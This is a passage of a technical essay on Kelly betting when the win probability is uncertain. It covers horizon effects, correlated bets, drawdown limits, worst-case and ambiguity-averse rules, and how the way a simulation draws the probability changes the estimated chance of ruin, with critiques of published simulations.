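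A bettor who can change her stake as results come in faces a similar problem. Browne and Whitt proved that a logarithmic bettor should always act on her current posterior mean, but that this rule fails for other power utilities. With two bets, a win on the first raises the bettor's posterior mean and makes the second bet worth more to her, while a loss does the opposite. If her risk aversion is 2, the better second bet makes an extra dollar less valuable to her after a win than after a loss, so she should stake slightly less on the first bet. Her best first stake is 4.95%, while the posterior mean alone would give 5.01%. The effect is reversed for the square-root investor in Ferguson and Gilstein's example, who has a risk aversion of ½ and so bets more.

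The difference grows with the number of bets to come. Bismuth, Guéant and Pu (2016), in *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty*, solved the problem for an investor who doesn't know a share's average return and learns about it from the price. With a normal prior, their formula for the first stake reduces to m/(g + (g − 1)Ns²), the same as for the bettor who fixes her stake in advance. Later stakes use the same formula, with the current mean, the current variance and the number of bets still to come. If the bettor's mean is still 0.55 after 50 of the 100 bets, she should stake 3.9%, and if it is still 0.55 on the last bet, she should stake 5%.

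Bismuth and colleagues call this the learning-anticipation effect and describe the investor as prudently waiting for a better estimate. The name is somewhat misleading, because a bettor who will never learn anything should start with the same stake. Whether or not the bettor learns, early losses tend to come when p is low, which also makes the remaining bets worth less.

For a risk aversion below 1, the stake rises with the horizon instead. At g = ½ the formula gives about 39% for 20 bets, compared with 20% for one, and at 41 bets the stake becomes infinite. This happens because the normal prior allows an edge of any size. A real bettor would never face an infinite stake, since a win probability can't exceed 1, but the result is a reason to avoid combining low risk aversion with a prior that has no upper limit.

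### How slowly a cautious bettor gains

Doubt about p also changes how much a long series is worth. Miyata and Sekine (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Power-utility Grows Hyperbolically in the Long Run*, present a result that they proved with Hayashi for risk aversion above 1. If the investor knows the edge, the gap between her expected utility and its upper limit shrinks exponentially as the series gets longer. If she doesn't, and her prior gives some weight to edges close to zero, the gap shrinks hyperbolically. With one investment and no interest, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of bets, so she needs four times as many bets to halve it. This rate depends only on the number of different investments, not the shape of the prior.

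This is because, in N bets, she can't tell an edge much smaller than 1/√N from zero and can hardly profit from it. The probability that her edge is that small is proportional to 1/√N. Enormous profits at other values of p do little to make up for this, because her utility has an upper bound when her risk aversion is above 1.

The table gives certainty equivalents per dollar of starting wealth for a bettor with a risk aversion of 2. The calculation uses the small-stake approximation and assumes that the edge is normally distributed and that she can back either side.

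| Bets | p known to be 0.55 | p uncertain, told at the start | Updates, best stake for the horizon | Updates, half Kelly on the current mean | Best single stake, never changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 72 billion | 13.6 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 1.23 |

Over 100 bets, half Kelly on the current mean is almost as good as the best possible strategy, and most of the gain comes from updating the mean. Half Kelly on the mean gives up 19% of the certainty equivalent at 1,000 bets and 40% at 10,000, so the exact horizon correction matters more over thousands of bets. A bettor who never changes her stake gains very little from a longer series, because no single stake is safe both when p is above one half and when it is below.

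Half Kelly on the current mean would still leave her richer in almost every long series. Miyata and Sekine show that its long-run growth rate exceeds the best strategy's by (g − 1)/(2g²) times the squared edge, or 0.00125 per bet when g is 2 and the true edge is 0.10. The best strategy gives up this growth to protect her in the rare cases where p is close to one half. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a risk aversion of 2 describes how she feels about wealth many years from now. Samuelson's objection that being almost certain to end up richer isn't always better also applies here.

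Miyata and Sekine also compare the investor with one who knows the edge from the start. For logarithmic utility, the ratio of the two investors' expected utilities approaches 1, and Miyata and Sekine conclude that the loss from uncertainty becomes negligible. For higher risk aversion, the ratio does not approach 1. Measured in money, however, uncertainty hurts the logarithmic investor more. At a risk aversion of g, knowing p eventually multiplies the certainty equivalent by √(g/(g − 1)), which is 1.41 for g = 2 and 1.22 for g = 3. For the logarithmic investor this factor grows without limit, and her loss is negligible only as a share of her total log wealth.

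### Several bets at once

Under logarithmic utility, the spread leaves the stake unchanged only when the bettor sees each result before placing the next bet. She may have to bet on ten football matches that kick off at the same time, using win probabilities from the same model. If the model overestimates her chances, it probably does so for all ten bets.

In the extreme case, ten even-money bets share one unknown p, with the posterior from the example. If she knew p was 0.55, the best stake on each would be 9.0%, a little less than 10% because the bets all draw on the same money. With p unknown, it is 7.6%. Staking 9.0% anyway would reduce her expected log growth for the afternoon from 0.0395 to 0.0376, about 5%.

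The quadratic approximation that Busseti and colleagues derive shows where the difference comes from. It replaces expected log growth by the expected profit minus half the expected squared profit. For n bets with the same stake f, the expected profit is nmf and the expected squared profit is n(1 + (n − 1)(m² + s²))f², so the best stake is

f = m / (1 + (n − 1)(m² + s²))

which gives 9.2% for ten bets with a known p and 7.7% with the example's spread, close to the exact figures. The term in s² comes from pairs of bets. Any two of her bets have a correlation of only about 0.024, but ten bets make 45 pairs, and together they raise the variance of the total profit by 22%.

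Only the mean matters here too, provided she takes the mean probability of each joint result. Her probability of losing all ten bets is the average of (1 − p)¹⁰ over her posterior, or 0.10%. Treating the bets as independent, each with a 0.45 chance of losing, gives 0.034%. A simulation gets this right if it draws one p, plays all ten bets with it, and then draws again. Drawing a new p for every match would make the errors in p independent and bring the stake back to 9.0%.

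Most real cases lie between the two. Some of a model's errors, such as a wrong estimate of home advantage, affect every match, while others affect a single team. In the formula, s² then stands for only the shared part of the variance. If half of the variance is shared, the best stake is about 8.3%. Metel's horse-race calculation needed only mean probabilities because it dealt with one race, in which a single horse wins. Someone betting on several races at once also needs to know how the errors are correlated, which average probabilities don't show.

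### Limits on drawdown

A bettor may also want at most a 10% chance of ever losing half her starting wealth. In risk-constrained Kelly gambling, the method of Busseti and colleagues, she first converts this limit into one number, λ, the logarithm of the acceptable chance divided by the logarithm of the fraction of starting wealth at the limit. Here λ is ln 0.1/ln 0.5, or 3.32. She then maximises growth among the stakes for which the average of (wealth factor)^−λ is at most 1.

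For a small even-money bet, the condition limits the stake to 2m/(λ + 1). If p is known to be 0.55, the limit is about 4.6%, a little under half Kelly. The same λ also bounds the chance of a fall of any other size. The chance of losing 30% is below 0.7^3.32, or 31%, and the chance of losing 90% is below 0.05%.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, simulating 10,000 series of 100 rounds. With full Kelly, wealth grew at a rate of 0.062 per round, but 40% of the series lost 30% or more of the starting wealth. When they limited the chance of such a loss to 10%, wealth grew at 0.043 and 7.3% of the series lost that much. At an actual risk of 10%, the growth rate was about 0.035 with fractional Kelly and 0.047 with constrained bets. In a second test, with returns more like those of shares, fractional Kelly did as well as the constrained bets.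 In both tests, they drew the simulated returns from the distribution they had used to choose the bets.

Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, calls the condition a "drawdown surrogate". He studied bets on which of several outcomes will happen, such as a horse race in which the bookmaker takes a margin. In his model the condition changes how much the bettor puts on each outcome she backs, but not which outcomes she backs. So if wrong probabilities lead her to back the wrong horses, she will still back them under a tighter limit.

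The guarantee can fail badly when the estimate of p is too high. Suppose the bettor uses her observed win rate of 0.60 in the formula and stakes 9.3% of her wealth. If p is really 0.55, her chance of ever losing half her wealth is about 45%, instead of the 10% limit she set.

Using the posterior mean is better, but it isn't enough if she never changes her stake. If she always stakes 4.6%, her chance of losing half her wealth at some point is nearly 40%, averaged over the posterior. No constant stake above zero can meet a 10% limit on that chance over an unlimited series. The posterior gives a 26% chance that p is 0.50 or lower, and in that case she will eventually lose half her wealth at any constant stake.

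She can meet it by applying the condition to her current posterior mean before each bet. For an even-money bet, this means staking about 46% of the Kelly stake for that mean, and nothing when the mean is one half or lower. Under her own beliefs, wealth raised to the power −λ then can't rise on average from one bet to the next, so by Ville's inequality her chance of ever falling to half is at most 10%. As at full Kelly, this limit is an average over her prior, and the chance is higher if p is close to 0.50.

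Another approach doesn't use p at all. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) studies investors who limit how far their wealth can fall from its highest level so far, and finds the strategies that keep to the limit on every possible path of returns, whatever the probabilities are. Like earlier drawdown methods, it relies on a cushion, the amount by which current wealth exceeds the lowest level allowed. The investor puts only part of the cushion at risk, so her stakes shrink as her wealth nears that level.

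A simple version for the even-money bettor is to set aside half of her starting money permanently and bet 10% of the rest each time. Her first stake is 5% of her total wealth, and she can never fall below half of her starting money, even if p is 0.30. If p is at most one half, though, she will eventually lose nearly all the money she hasn't set aside, so she still needs an estimate of p to decide whether to bet.

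### Worst-case Kelly

Some rules reduce the stake because p is uncertain, even for a single bet with no drawdown limit. One is worst-case Kelly, from Qingyun Sun and Stephen Boyd's *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*. It maximises growth under the least favourable probabilities in a chosen set, so on a single bet the bettor stakes the Kelly amount for the lowest p in the set.

If the set runs from 0.52 to 0.58, she stakes 4% at even money, and if p is 0.55 her growth rate is about 64% of the maximum. If the set contains 0.50, she doesn't bet. One standard deviation either side of the posterior mean gives a range of 0.47 to 0.63, so a bettor who uses that range doesn't bet, even though she thinks there is a 74% chance that the bet is favourable.

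The least favourable distribution is harder to find when there are many possible outcomes. Sun and Boyd show how to turn the problem into one that standard software can solve for several kinds of set. One kind contains the distributions that keep each probability within its own upper and lower limits, and another contains every distribution within a certain distance of the bettor's best estimate. In their example, a bettor backs horses to finish first or second in a race of 20, and the probability of each of the 190 possible top-two pairs can be up to 26% higher or lower than its estimate.

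| Growth rate | Ordinary Kelly bets | Worst-case Kelly bets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the estimated probabilities are right | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Under the worst allowed probabilities | −2.2% | 0.7% |

Worst-case Kelly necessarily does better in the second row, because it maximises that figure. The first row shows that it gives up about half the growth. Sun and Boyd chose the 26% so that ordinary Kelly would lose 2.2% in the worst case. They didn't estimate it from data, and a bettor who uses the method needs another basis for choosing the size of her set.

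One argument for such rules is that the bettor may not have a distribution she trusts. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey research on beliefs that a single prior can't represent. After 12 wins in 20, for example, the flat prior, Beta(10, 10) and the prior worth 200 earlier bets lead to stakes of 18%, 10% and about 2%. If she can't choose between the three, averaging over p within one of them doesn't tell her how much to stake. She could apply the worst-case rule to the three priors instead of to individual values of p, and stake about 2%. This is far less cautious than declining every bet whose range of possible p includes 0.50.

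A Bayesian would answer that the bettor could take a weighted average of the three priors, which gives a new prior with a single mean. If all three deserve equal weight after she has seen the record, the mean is 0.55 and she stakes 10%. The disagreement is about whether she has any reason to choose particular weights. She does if one of the priors rests on evidence about similar bets. Without comparable history, equal weights are a guess, and a low stake protects her if the guess is wrong.

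Some evidence suggests that the cautious rules work in markets. *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty* considers a fund manager who divides money among eight international share indices and allows for a set of priors. The worst-case portfolios changed less from month to month and did better on later data than portfolios from a Bayesian method or from the usual method of balancing average return against variance. But the paper also proves that in one special case the worst-case portfolio equals a shrinkage portfolio, and a Bayesian with a more sceptical prior would also hold a shrunken portfolio. So the evidence supports cautious estimates, but it doesn't show that investors should penalise doubt once their estimates are cautious enough.

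### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Worst-case Kelly uses only the least favourable member of the set. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a less extreme rule that uses the whole distribution. Ambiguity here means doubt about the probabilities themselves.

To value a stake, the bettor first calculates her expected utility for each possible p, as if that p were true. She then applies a second function, φ, to each of these values and averages the results over her distribution for p. If φ is a straight line, it doesn't affect her choice of stake, and she is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, low values count for more than high ones, and she dislikes uncertainty about p as a risk-averse person dislikes uncertainty about her wealth. The model therefore separates how uncertain she is, represented by the distribution, from how much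 the uncertainty bothers her, represented by φ.

It fits easily into the formula for a series of bets. Suppose she treats luck with a risk aversion of g, and treats doubt about p with a second number, h. The best constant stake for N bets becomes

f = m / (g + (h − 1)Ns²)

and when h equals g this is the Bayesian formula. A bettor with logarithmic utility who treats doubt with the number 2 should stake about 9.8% on one bet but only 2.9% on each of 100. To halve her stake on a single bet, h would have to be about 42. Even h = 10, which is very cautious, reduces it only to 8.2%. Doubt about p is a small part of the risk in one bet, so a bettor who declines the bet because p might be below one half is treating that doubt far more severely than the smooth model would at any moderate setting.

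The two rules also differ in how the stake responds to ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choices between known and unknown odds, notes that in the smooth model more ambiguity aversion changes behaviour in much the same way as more risk aversion. The bettor stakes less but always stakes something if the mean edge is positive. Under worst-case Kelly, a small change in the lower end of her set can move her from a positive stake to none. *Alpha as ambiguity* (Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2013) models an investor who chooses between a safe asset, a risky one and an ambiguous one, whose expected return is uncertain. She holds a positive amount of the ambiguous asset when its average return, adjusted for its correlation with the risky asset, exceeds the safe rate. Greater ambiguity aversion shrinks her holding but doesn't change its direction.

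### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians object that the mean already accounts for uncertainty about the win probability. If a coin is drawn afresh from the bag of 45% and 65% coins before every toss, the results have the same distribution as those of a coin known to win 55% of the time. A worst-case bettor who considers both coins possible stakes 10% on the known coin but nothing on the bag. She gives up growth of 0.0050 per bet, even though no betting record could show the bag to be riskier than the known coin. A bettor with smooth preferences and h = 10 stakes about 7.4% on the bag and gives up about 7% of the growth.

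The objection is convincing when the doubts about different bets are independent, because high and low values of p then balance out over the bettor's life. It is weaker for a single p that she will face again and again, or for a model error that affects all her bets. But in those cases an ordinary Bayesian with a risk aversion above 1, or with several bets open at once, already reduces her stakes, by the formulas above. A bettor needs φ only if she dislikes doubt about p more than an equal amount of risk from chance alone. Many people prefer known odds, but that doesn't show that they would be better off acting on the preference.

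Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth model a foundation that suits repeated bets. They derive it from axioms about a person's choices, and focus especially on cases where she believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. An even-money bettor is in this position because her win rate would eventually settle at p, so it makes sense to separate her attitude toward not knowing p from her attitude toward the luck of each bet. The axioms describe a consistent way to dislike ambiguity but don't determine how large h should be.

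Penalising doubt can also lead a bettor to make a plan today that she will not want to follow later. *The continuous-time pre-commitment KMM problem in incomplete markets* (2022) explains this for the original smooth model. At the start, she judges each possible p by how the whole plan would do if that p were true, including what she would win after results that never happen. After 50 bets, she judges it only by the bets that are left. Because the second function φ is curved, she can rank the same later stakes differently at the two times. A Bayesian who maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem, because her plan for any set of results is still the best one when those results arrive.

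There are two known ways to avoid inconsistent plans. The bettor can commit to her original plan, which is the case the 2022 paper solves. Or she can use a later version of the model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2009 and which applies φ afresh at each step. This makes her plans consistent, but explicit solutions are rare. Investors who don't know a share's average return face the same choice. *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) studies an investor who judges her final wealth as a whole, and its model also reduces to ordinary expected utility when φ is linear.

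## Simulation: wealth paths with a fixed and a drawn probability

Simulation is the usual way to see how a stake affects wealth over a long series of bets. A computer randomly generates the results of, say, 100 bets, calculates the bettor's final wealth, and repeats this thousands of times. Each run of 100 bets is called a path. When the bettor is unsure of the win probability p, the programmer has to choose which p to use to generate the wins and losses. That choice hardly affects growth, but it can more than double the apparent chance of a large loss.

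### Three ways to simulate an uncertain probability

Suppose the bettor stakes 10% of her wealth on each of 100 even-money bets and never changes that fraction. Her posterior for the win probability p is still Beta(22, 18), with a mean of 0.55. The simplest simulation fixes p at 0.55 for every bet. A second redraws p from the posterior before each bet, so a path uses 100 different values. A third draws p once at the start of each path and keeps it for all 100 bets.

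Our bettor faces the same p on every bet, so her simulation should draw p once per path. Redrawing p for every bet, like drawing a new coin from the mixed bag before every toss, gives the same results as fixing p at the mean, so it leaves out the effect of her uncertainty about p. Redrawing suits someone who bets on 100 unrelated events.

Mean log wealth is the same in all three designs. If she wins W of the 100 bets, the logarithm of her final wealth is

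W ln 1.1 + (100 − W) ln 0.9 = 0.2007W − 10.54

Log wealth is linear in W, and W averages 55 in every design, so mean log wealth is 0.50 and her typical final wealth is about 1.65 times her starting wealth. The risk differs greatly between designs, as the table shows for the 10% stake and the plug-in stake of 20%.

| Stake and design | Mean log wealth | Standard deviation | Ends below half | Ends below a tenth | Ends above ten times |
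| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, fixed or redrawn | 0.50 | 1.00 | 12% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10%, drawn once | 0.50 | 1.84 | 26% | 6% | 16% |
| 20%, fixed or redrawn | −0.01 | 2.02 | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| 20%, drawn once | −0.01 | 3.73 | 43% | 27% | 27% |

These percentages treat log wealth as normally distributed, which Hakobyan and Lototsky justify with the central limit theorem for a constant stake and a known p. Exact figures differ a little because the number of wins is a whole number. At a 10% stake, for example, the exact chance of ending below half is 13% with p fixed and 27% with p drawn once.

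Drawing p once also produces more very good outcomes. Mean final wealth is 2.7 times the starting amount when p is fixed and about 8 times when it is drawn once, because a few paths have a p well above 0.55. Reporting mean wealth therefore makes uncertainty about p look attractive, while reporting the chance of a large loss makes it look dangerous. Mean log wealth, which determines the growth-maximising stake, is the same in both cases.

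### Where the extra risk comes from

When p is drawn once, the variance of the number of wins in N bets has two parts, luck and doubt about p:

N × (average of p(1 − p)) + N² × (variance of p)

In the example, luck in the individual bets contributes 100 × 0.2415 = 24.1 to the variance of the number of wins, and uncertainty about p contributes 10,000 × 0.00604 = 60.4. A win leaves log wealth 0.2007 higher than a loss would, so multiplying both contributions by 0.2007² gives the corresponding amounts for the variance of log wealth, 0.97 and 2.43. These add up to 3.40, and the square root is the standard deviation of 1.84 in the table. With p fixed at 0.55, the variance of log wealth is 1.00.

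She ends below half her starting wealth if her final log wealth is below −0.69, which is 1.19 below the mean. That is 1.2 standard deviations when p is fixed, which gives a probability of 12%, and 0.65 standard deviations when p is drawn once, which gives 26%.

At the 20% stake, a win instead of a loss adds 0.4055 to log wealth, so both standard deviations roughly double. Mean log wealth is now about zero, so she often ends with less than half her starting money even when p is known. Uncertainty about p therefore raises that chance by only 6 percentage points, but it doubles the chance of losing nine tenths of her money.

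Markov (2025), in *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach*, derives the exact distribution of wealth for this case. Uncertainty about the win probability multiplies the variance of log wealth after N bets by (40 + N)/41, because her prior and record together count as 40 results. The multiplier is 1 for a single bet, 1.5 for 20 bets, 3.4 for 100 and 25 for 1,000. She therefore doesn't need a simulation if she only wants to know where she might end up after a fixed number of bets at a constant stake.

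Markov also works out what happens if the quantity being estimated drifts, as a football team's strength might. Drift adds a third part to the variance, and this part grows with the cube of the number of bets. If p wandered by about half a percentage point from one bet to the next, drift would add about 0.33 to the variance of 3.40 after 100 bets, and eight times that amount after 200.

Markov uses the variance to explain half Kelly. His investor maximises mean log wealth minus a penalty, which is half the variance of log wealth times a number that measures how much she dislikes variation. If that number is 1 and p is known and close to one half, the best stake is about half Kelly. Markov finds this explanation more natural than power utility, but with p drawn once, his rule gives our bettor the same stakes as power utility with a risk aversion of 2, because the two rules agree when log wealth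 is close to normal.

The split also applies to shares. Stock market returns tend to partly reverse over time, which should make shares relatively less risky for long-term investors. Pástor and Stambaugh (2012), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, found that uncertainty, especially about the expected return, more than offsets this effect, even with two centuries of data. The result depends on the prior. An investor who is sure that shares have a higher expected return than safe assets faces less uncertainty, so shares can still be less volatile for her in the long run.

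### If she never revises the stake

Over a very long series, luck averages out and the growth rate on each path settles at the rate for that path's p. With a 10% stake, that rate is zero when p is 0.525. The posterior gives about a 37% chance that p is lower, so her wealth eventually goes to zero in about 37% of paths.

For a known p, the drawdown formula for the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is x^(2e/f − 1). The chance is 1 where growth is zero or negative. When p is drawn once, the chance is the average of these values over the posterior.

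| Wealth ever falls to | 10% stake, p = 0.55 | 10% stake, drawn once | 20% stake, p = 0.55 | 20% stake, drawn once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A half | 50% | 54% | 100% | 75% |
| A tenth | 10% | 43% | 100% | 60% |
| A hundredth | 1% | 40% | 100% | 55% |

At a 10% stake, drawing p instead of fixing it barely changes the chance of being halved, because halving is already common with a fixed p. The chance of falling to a tenth rises from 10% to 43%. Of those 43 points, 37 come from paths where p is too low for the stake, and 6 come from bad luck on the other paths.

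At a 20% stake, uncertainty about p lowers the chance of a deep fall in wealth. If p is exactly 0.55, 20% is about twice the Kelly stake, and a fall of any size is certain sooner or later. If p is drawn once for each path, about half the paths have a higher p, for which a 20% stake is sustainable.

Halving the stake to 5% reduces the long-run risk much less than the formula for a known p suggests. The chance of ever falling to a tenth of her starting wealth is 0.1% if p is fixed at 0.55 and about 34% if p is drawn once. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 26% of paths where p is 0.50 or lower. The smaller stake does delay the losses. With a fair coin, losing nine tenths of her wealth typically takes about 460 bets at a 10% stake and about 1,840 at 5%.

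The constant-stake figures apply to a bettor who never adjusts to her results. Few bettors would keep the same stake through hundreds of losing bets, so the 43% overstates the danger for those who do adjust. If a bettor updates after each bet and stakes full Kelly on her current mean, her chance of ever falling to a tenth of her starting wealth is at most 10%, by the bound for updating bettors.

### How many draws are needed

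A simulated percentage has a sampling error, just like a percentage from a survey. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviews how researchers choose the number of repetitions. Of 87 published simulation studies that reported a number, only four gave any reason for it. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of any percentage is at most half a percentage point. But 200 paths of each kind would usually be enough to show the effect of drawing p once, which is the difference between 12% and 26%.

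Finding the best stake takes many more bets, because the growth curve is so flat near its peak. In the example, the growth rate is 0.0050 per bet at a 10% stake and 0.0048 at 12%. If the programmer applies both stakes to the same simulated wins and losses, the 12% stake comes out ahead whenever the simulated win rate is above 55.5%, half a point above the true rate. The standard error of the win rate over n bets is √(0.2475/n), which is a quarter of a point after about 40,000 bets. At that length, the simulated win rate would have to be more than two standard errors too high to reverse the ranking.

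If each stake gets its own random numbers, the luck no longer cancels out. The change in log wealth from one bet has a standard deviation of about 0.10 at a 10% stake and 0.12 at 12%, while the average changes for the two stakes differ by 0.0002. Reaching the same reliability takes about 2.4 million bets for each stake.

Drawing p once per path makes the comparison harder, because bets in the same path share the same error in p. With paths of 100 bets and the same draws for both stakes, the comparison takes about 1,350 paths, or 135,000 bets. A shortcut is to calculate the growth rate from the formula for each draw of p instead of simulating the bets. About 1,000 draws are then enough, because p varies much less than the result of a bet.

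### Small shifts when p is redrawn for every bet

The interactive web post *Why fractional Kelly?* simulates 100 portfolios, each making 100 even-money bets, and draws a new p for every bet from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70. The best stake falls from 40% to 38% when the standard deviation of p is 5 points, and to 36% when it is 20 points. Redrawing p for every bet is equivalent to fixing it at the mean, so the spread can't have caused either shift.

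The best stake in the simulation is the one with the highest median wealth. At any given stake, a portfolio with more wins ends with more money, so the median portfolio is the one with the median number of wins. The best stake is 40% for a portfolio that wins 70 of 100 bets, 38% for 69 wins and 36% for 68. The two shifts therefore correspond to one and two fewer wins in the median portfolio.

With only 100 portfolios, the median number of wins has a standard error of about 0.6. Even if every bet has exactly a 70% chance of winning, the median will be 69 or lower in about one run in six, so the 2-point shift is well within the range expected from chance.

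The larger shift also occurs because a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points produces some values above 1, which the simulation cuts back to 1. This lowers the mean of p from 0.70 to about 0.694 and the best stake to 38.8%. The rest of the fall to 36% must be due to chance, which would produce a result that low in about one run in 20. When the standard deviation is 50 points, cutting p back to between 0 and 1 lowers its mean to about 0.634 and the best stake to 27%. A footnote in the post also suggests that the change in the mean moves the stake.

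A stake estimated from simulated bets is uncertain in the same way as one estimated from real bets, for which Sinclair calculated the variance. This matters even more when the simulation includes rare events. In another example from the post, a share has a 60% chance of rising by a quarter and a 40% chance of falling by a quarter, so the Kelly stake is 80%. With a 1% chance of a total loss, the simulated best stake falls to 46%, and with a 2% chance it falls to 39%. Calculating the growth-maximising stakes directly gives about 52% and 38%, if the total losses replace some of the ordinary falls. The post says the 46% figure is imprecise and gives a range of 45% to 60%. Ten thousand simulated bets include only about 100 total losses, too few to estimate their effect precisely. Even so, a small risk of total loss reduces the right stake far more than any plausible spread in p does.

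### Stakes chosen for a bad outcome

The post also suggests that people who bet half Kelly may want to do well in an unlucky case, such as the 10th percentile of final wealth. For the 70% bet, the stake that maximizes 10th-percentile wealth is 28%. For a bet that wins 30% of the time and pays four to one, it is 5%, compared with a Kelly stake of 13%.

Both figures follow from the number of wins. The 10th percentile of the number of wins is 64 out of 100 for the first bet and 24 for the second. The Kelly stakes for win rates of 64% and 24% are 28% and 5%. In general, the constant stake that maximises a given percentile of final wealth is the Kelly stake for the win rate at the same percentile.

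The spread of p does change this stake when p is drawn once. Suppose the even-money bettor wants to maximize her 25th-percentile wealth after 100 bets. If p is known to be 0.55, the 25th percentile is 52 wins, and she should stake 4% of her wealth on each bet. If p is drawn once, the 25th percentile is 49 wins, and she shouldn't bet.

In a very long series of bets, the win rate on each path approaches the p drawn for that path, so the best stake for the 25th percentile of wealth approaches the Kelly stake for the 25th percentile of p. Lefler recommends this stake, so his rule is right for someone who will never revise her stake and who judges a plan by the 25th percentile of long-run wealth.

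He tested it with simulations that draw p once per path. Each simulation runs 2,000 paths of 200 even-money bets, and each path starts with $100,000. His first scenario uses the record of 7 wins in 12. His last uses the same record and stakes, but the true p is 0.52 on every path. The table shows the median final bankroll and the median largest fall from a peak.

| Stake | Final bankroll, p from the posterior | Largest fall | Final bankroll, p = 0.52 | Largest fall |
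| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (25th percentile) | $100,000 | 0% | $100,000 | 0% |
| 2% (fixed) | $161,617 | 17% | $112,751 | 23% |
| 13.1% (median) | $544,447 | 78% | $50,466 | 91% |
| 29.3% (75th percentile) | $59,825 | 99% | $144 | 100% |

Lefler considers the last scenario, which fixes p at 0.52, the crucial one because the 25th percentile stake loses nothing in it. But that stake is zero, so it can never lose money, and a flat 2% stake leaves more money in both scenarios. The last scenario also adds no new kind of uncertainty. About 36% of the draws in the first scenario have a p below 0.52, so its results already include paths like these. Fixing p at 0.52 shows what happens to bettors who are unlucky enough to have a low p and leaves out the equally relevant paths where p is high.

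With more evidence, the cautious stake is above zero, and it is easier to judge how much growth it gives up. After 15 wins in 25, the 25th percentile stake is 8.1% and the median path ends with about $1.6 million, against $8.5 million for the median stake of 20.6%. The cautious stake gets 62% of the median stake's log growth, and its typical largest fall is 48% instead of 87%. After 32 wins in 50, it gets 90% of the log growth, but its typical largest fall is still 77%.

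These simulations reuse the same draws of p for every stake but flip new coins for each stake. In the first scenario, the median bankrolls for the 2% and 13.1% stakes are exactly what 113 wins in 200 would produce, while the median for the 29.3% stake corresponds to 114 wins. The extra win raised that median from about $32,700 to $59,825. Using the same coin flips for every stake would have prevented this.

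### A wrong probability instead of an uncertain one

Many simulations meant to show the effect of uncertainty actually give the bettor a wrong p. In *Underbetting the Market*, Grant and Johnstone simulate an investor who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. She can bet on heads at even money and keeps the rest of her wealth in bonds that pay 5% per toss. Because betting means giving up that interest, her Kelly stake is 15.8% of her wealth instead of 20%. They compare it with 30% of Kelly, a stake of 4.7%, over 30 tosses and 100,000 simulated paths.

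| | Full Kelly, p = 0.60 | 30% of Kelly, p = 0.60 | Full Kelly, p = 0.525 | 30% of Kelly, p = 0.525 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth factor per toss | 1.062 | 1.056 | 1.038 | 1.049 |
| Chance of ending below starting wealth | 2.1% | 0% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Chance of ending at twice starting wealth or less | 9.7% | 0% | 32.3% | 0.1% |

They describe the growth of the two stakes as quite similar when p is 0.60. But bonds alone grow by a factor of 1.05, so staking 30% of Kelly gives only about half the extra growth that betting offers, as the formula c(2 − c) predicts when c is 0.3.

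When p is 0.525, the coin has no edge over the bonds, because a 52.5% chance of doubling the stake has an expected return of 5%, the same as the interest. The best stake is then zero, so any simulation with these numbers will favour the smaller of two stakes. If p were 0.55, the best stake would be 5.3%, a third of her full Kelly stake, and 30% of Kelly would be close to ideal. If p were 0.58, the best stake would be 11.6%, and 30% of Kelly would be too cautious. The result depends on how large an error Grant and Johnstone assume.

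The investor overestimates p on every path, so the simulation changes the mean of p and leaves its spread at zero. A test of the spread could draw p once per path, with 0.525 and 0.675 equally likely. The mean would then be 0.60, and average growth at each stake would match the first two columns. Only the range of outcomes would widen. An investor who thinks 0.525 and 0.60 equally likely has a mean of 0.5625, for which the Kelly stake is half of 15.8%.

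In 28% of paths when p is 0.60, both investors end up with less than the bonds would have paid, because at either stake they need at least 17 heads in 30 tosses to beat the bonds. The shortfall is larger at full Kelly. After 16 heads, a dollar has become $3.30 at full Kelly and $4.29 at 30% of Kelly, compared with $4.32 in bonds.

Grant and Johnstone's other simulation uses the American stock market. They separate the worst 30 of 1,182 monthly returns (about 2.5%) and build simulated histories in which such months occur more often. An investor with logarithmic utility should invest 2.21 times her wealth if she expects these months 2.5% of the time, but only a quarter of it if she expects them 6% of the time. Grant and Johnstone conclude that slight doubts about the future can explain why people hold few shares.

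The lower mean again accounts for most of the change in the stake. When the frequency of bad months rises from 3% to 6%, the average return above the interest rate falls from 0.58% to 0.10% a month, while the variance rises by only a quarter. The assumed doubt is also large. If months were independent, the standard error of a frequency of 2.5% over 1,182 months would be less than half a percentage point, which puts 6% more than seven standard errors away. Bad months cluster, so the real uncertainty is larger, but an investor who averaged over a reasonable posterior would still be much closer to 2.5% than to 6%. The simulation shows how sensitive the stake is to pessimism, but it doesn't test whether that pessimism is justified.

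### Estimated models and uncertain price moves

Metel tested plug-in probabilities and probabilities averaged by simulation on the results of horse races in Tokyo. He split 6,000 races into five sets of 1,200, started each set with a wealth of 500, and averaged the final wealth across the sets. The plug-in probabilities gave 1,039 and the averaged probabilities gave 1,044. This small difference is expected, since averaging barely changed the probabilities.

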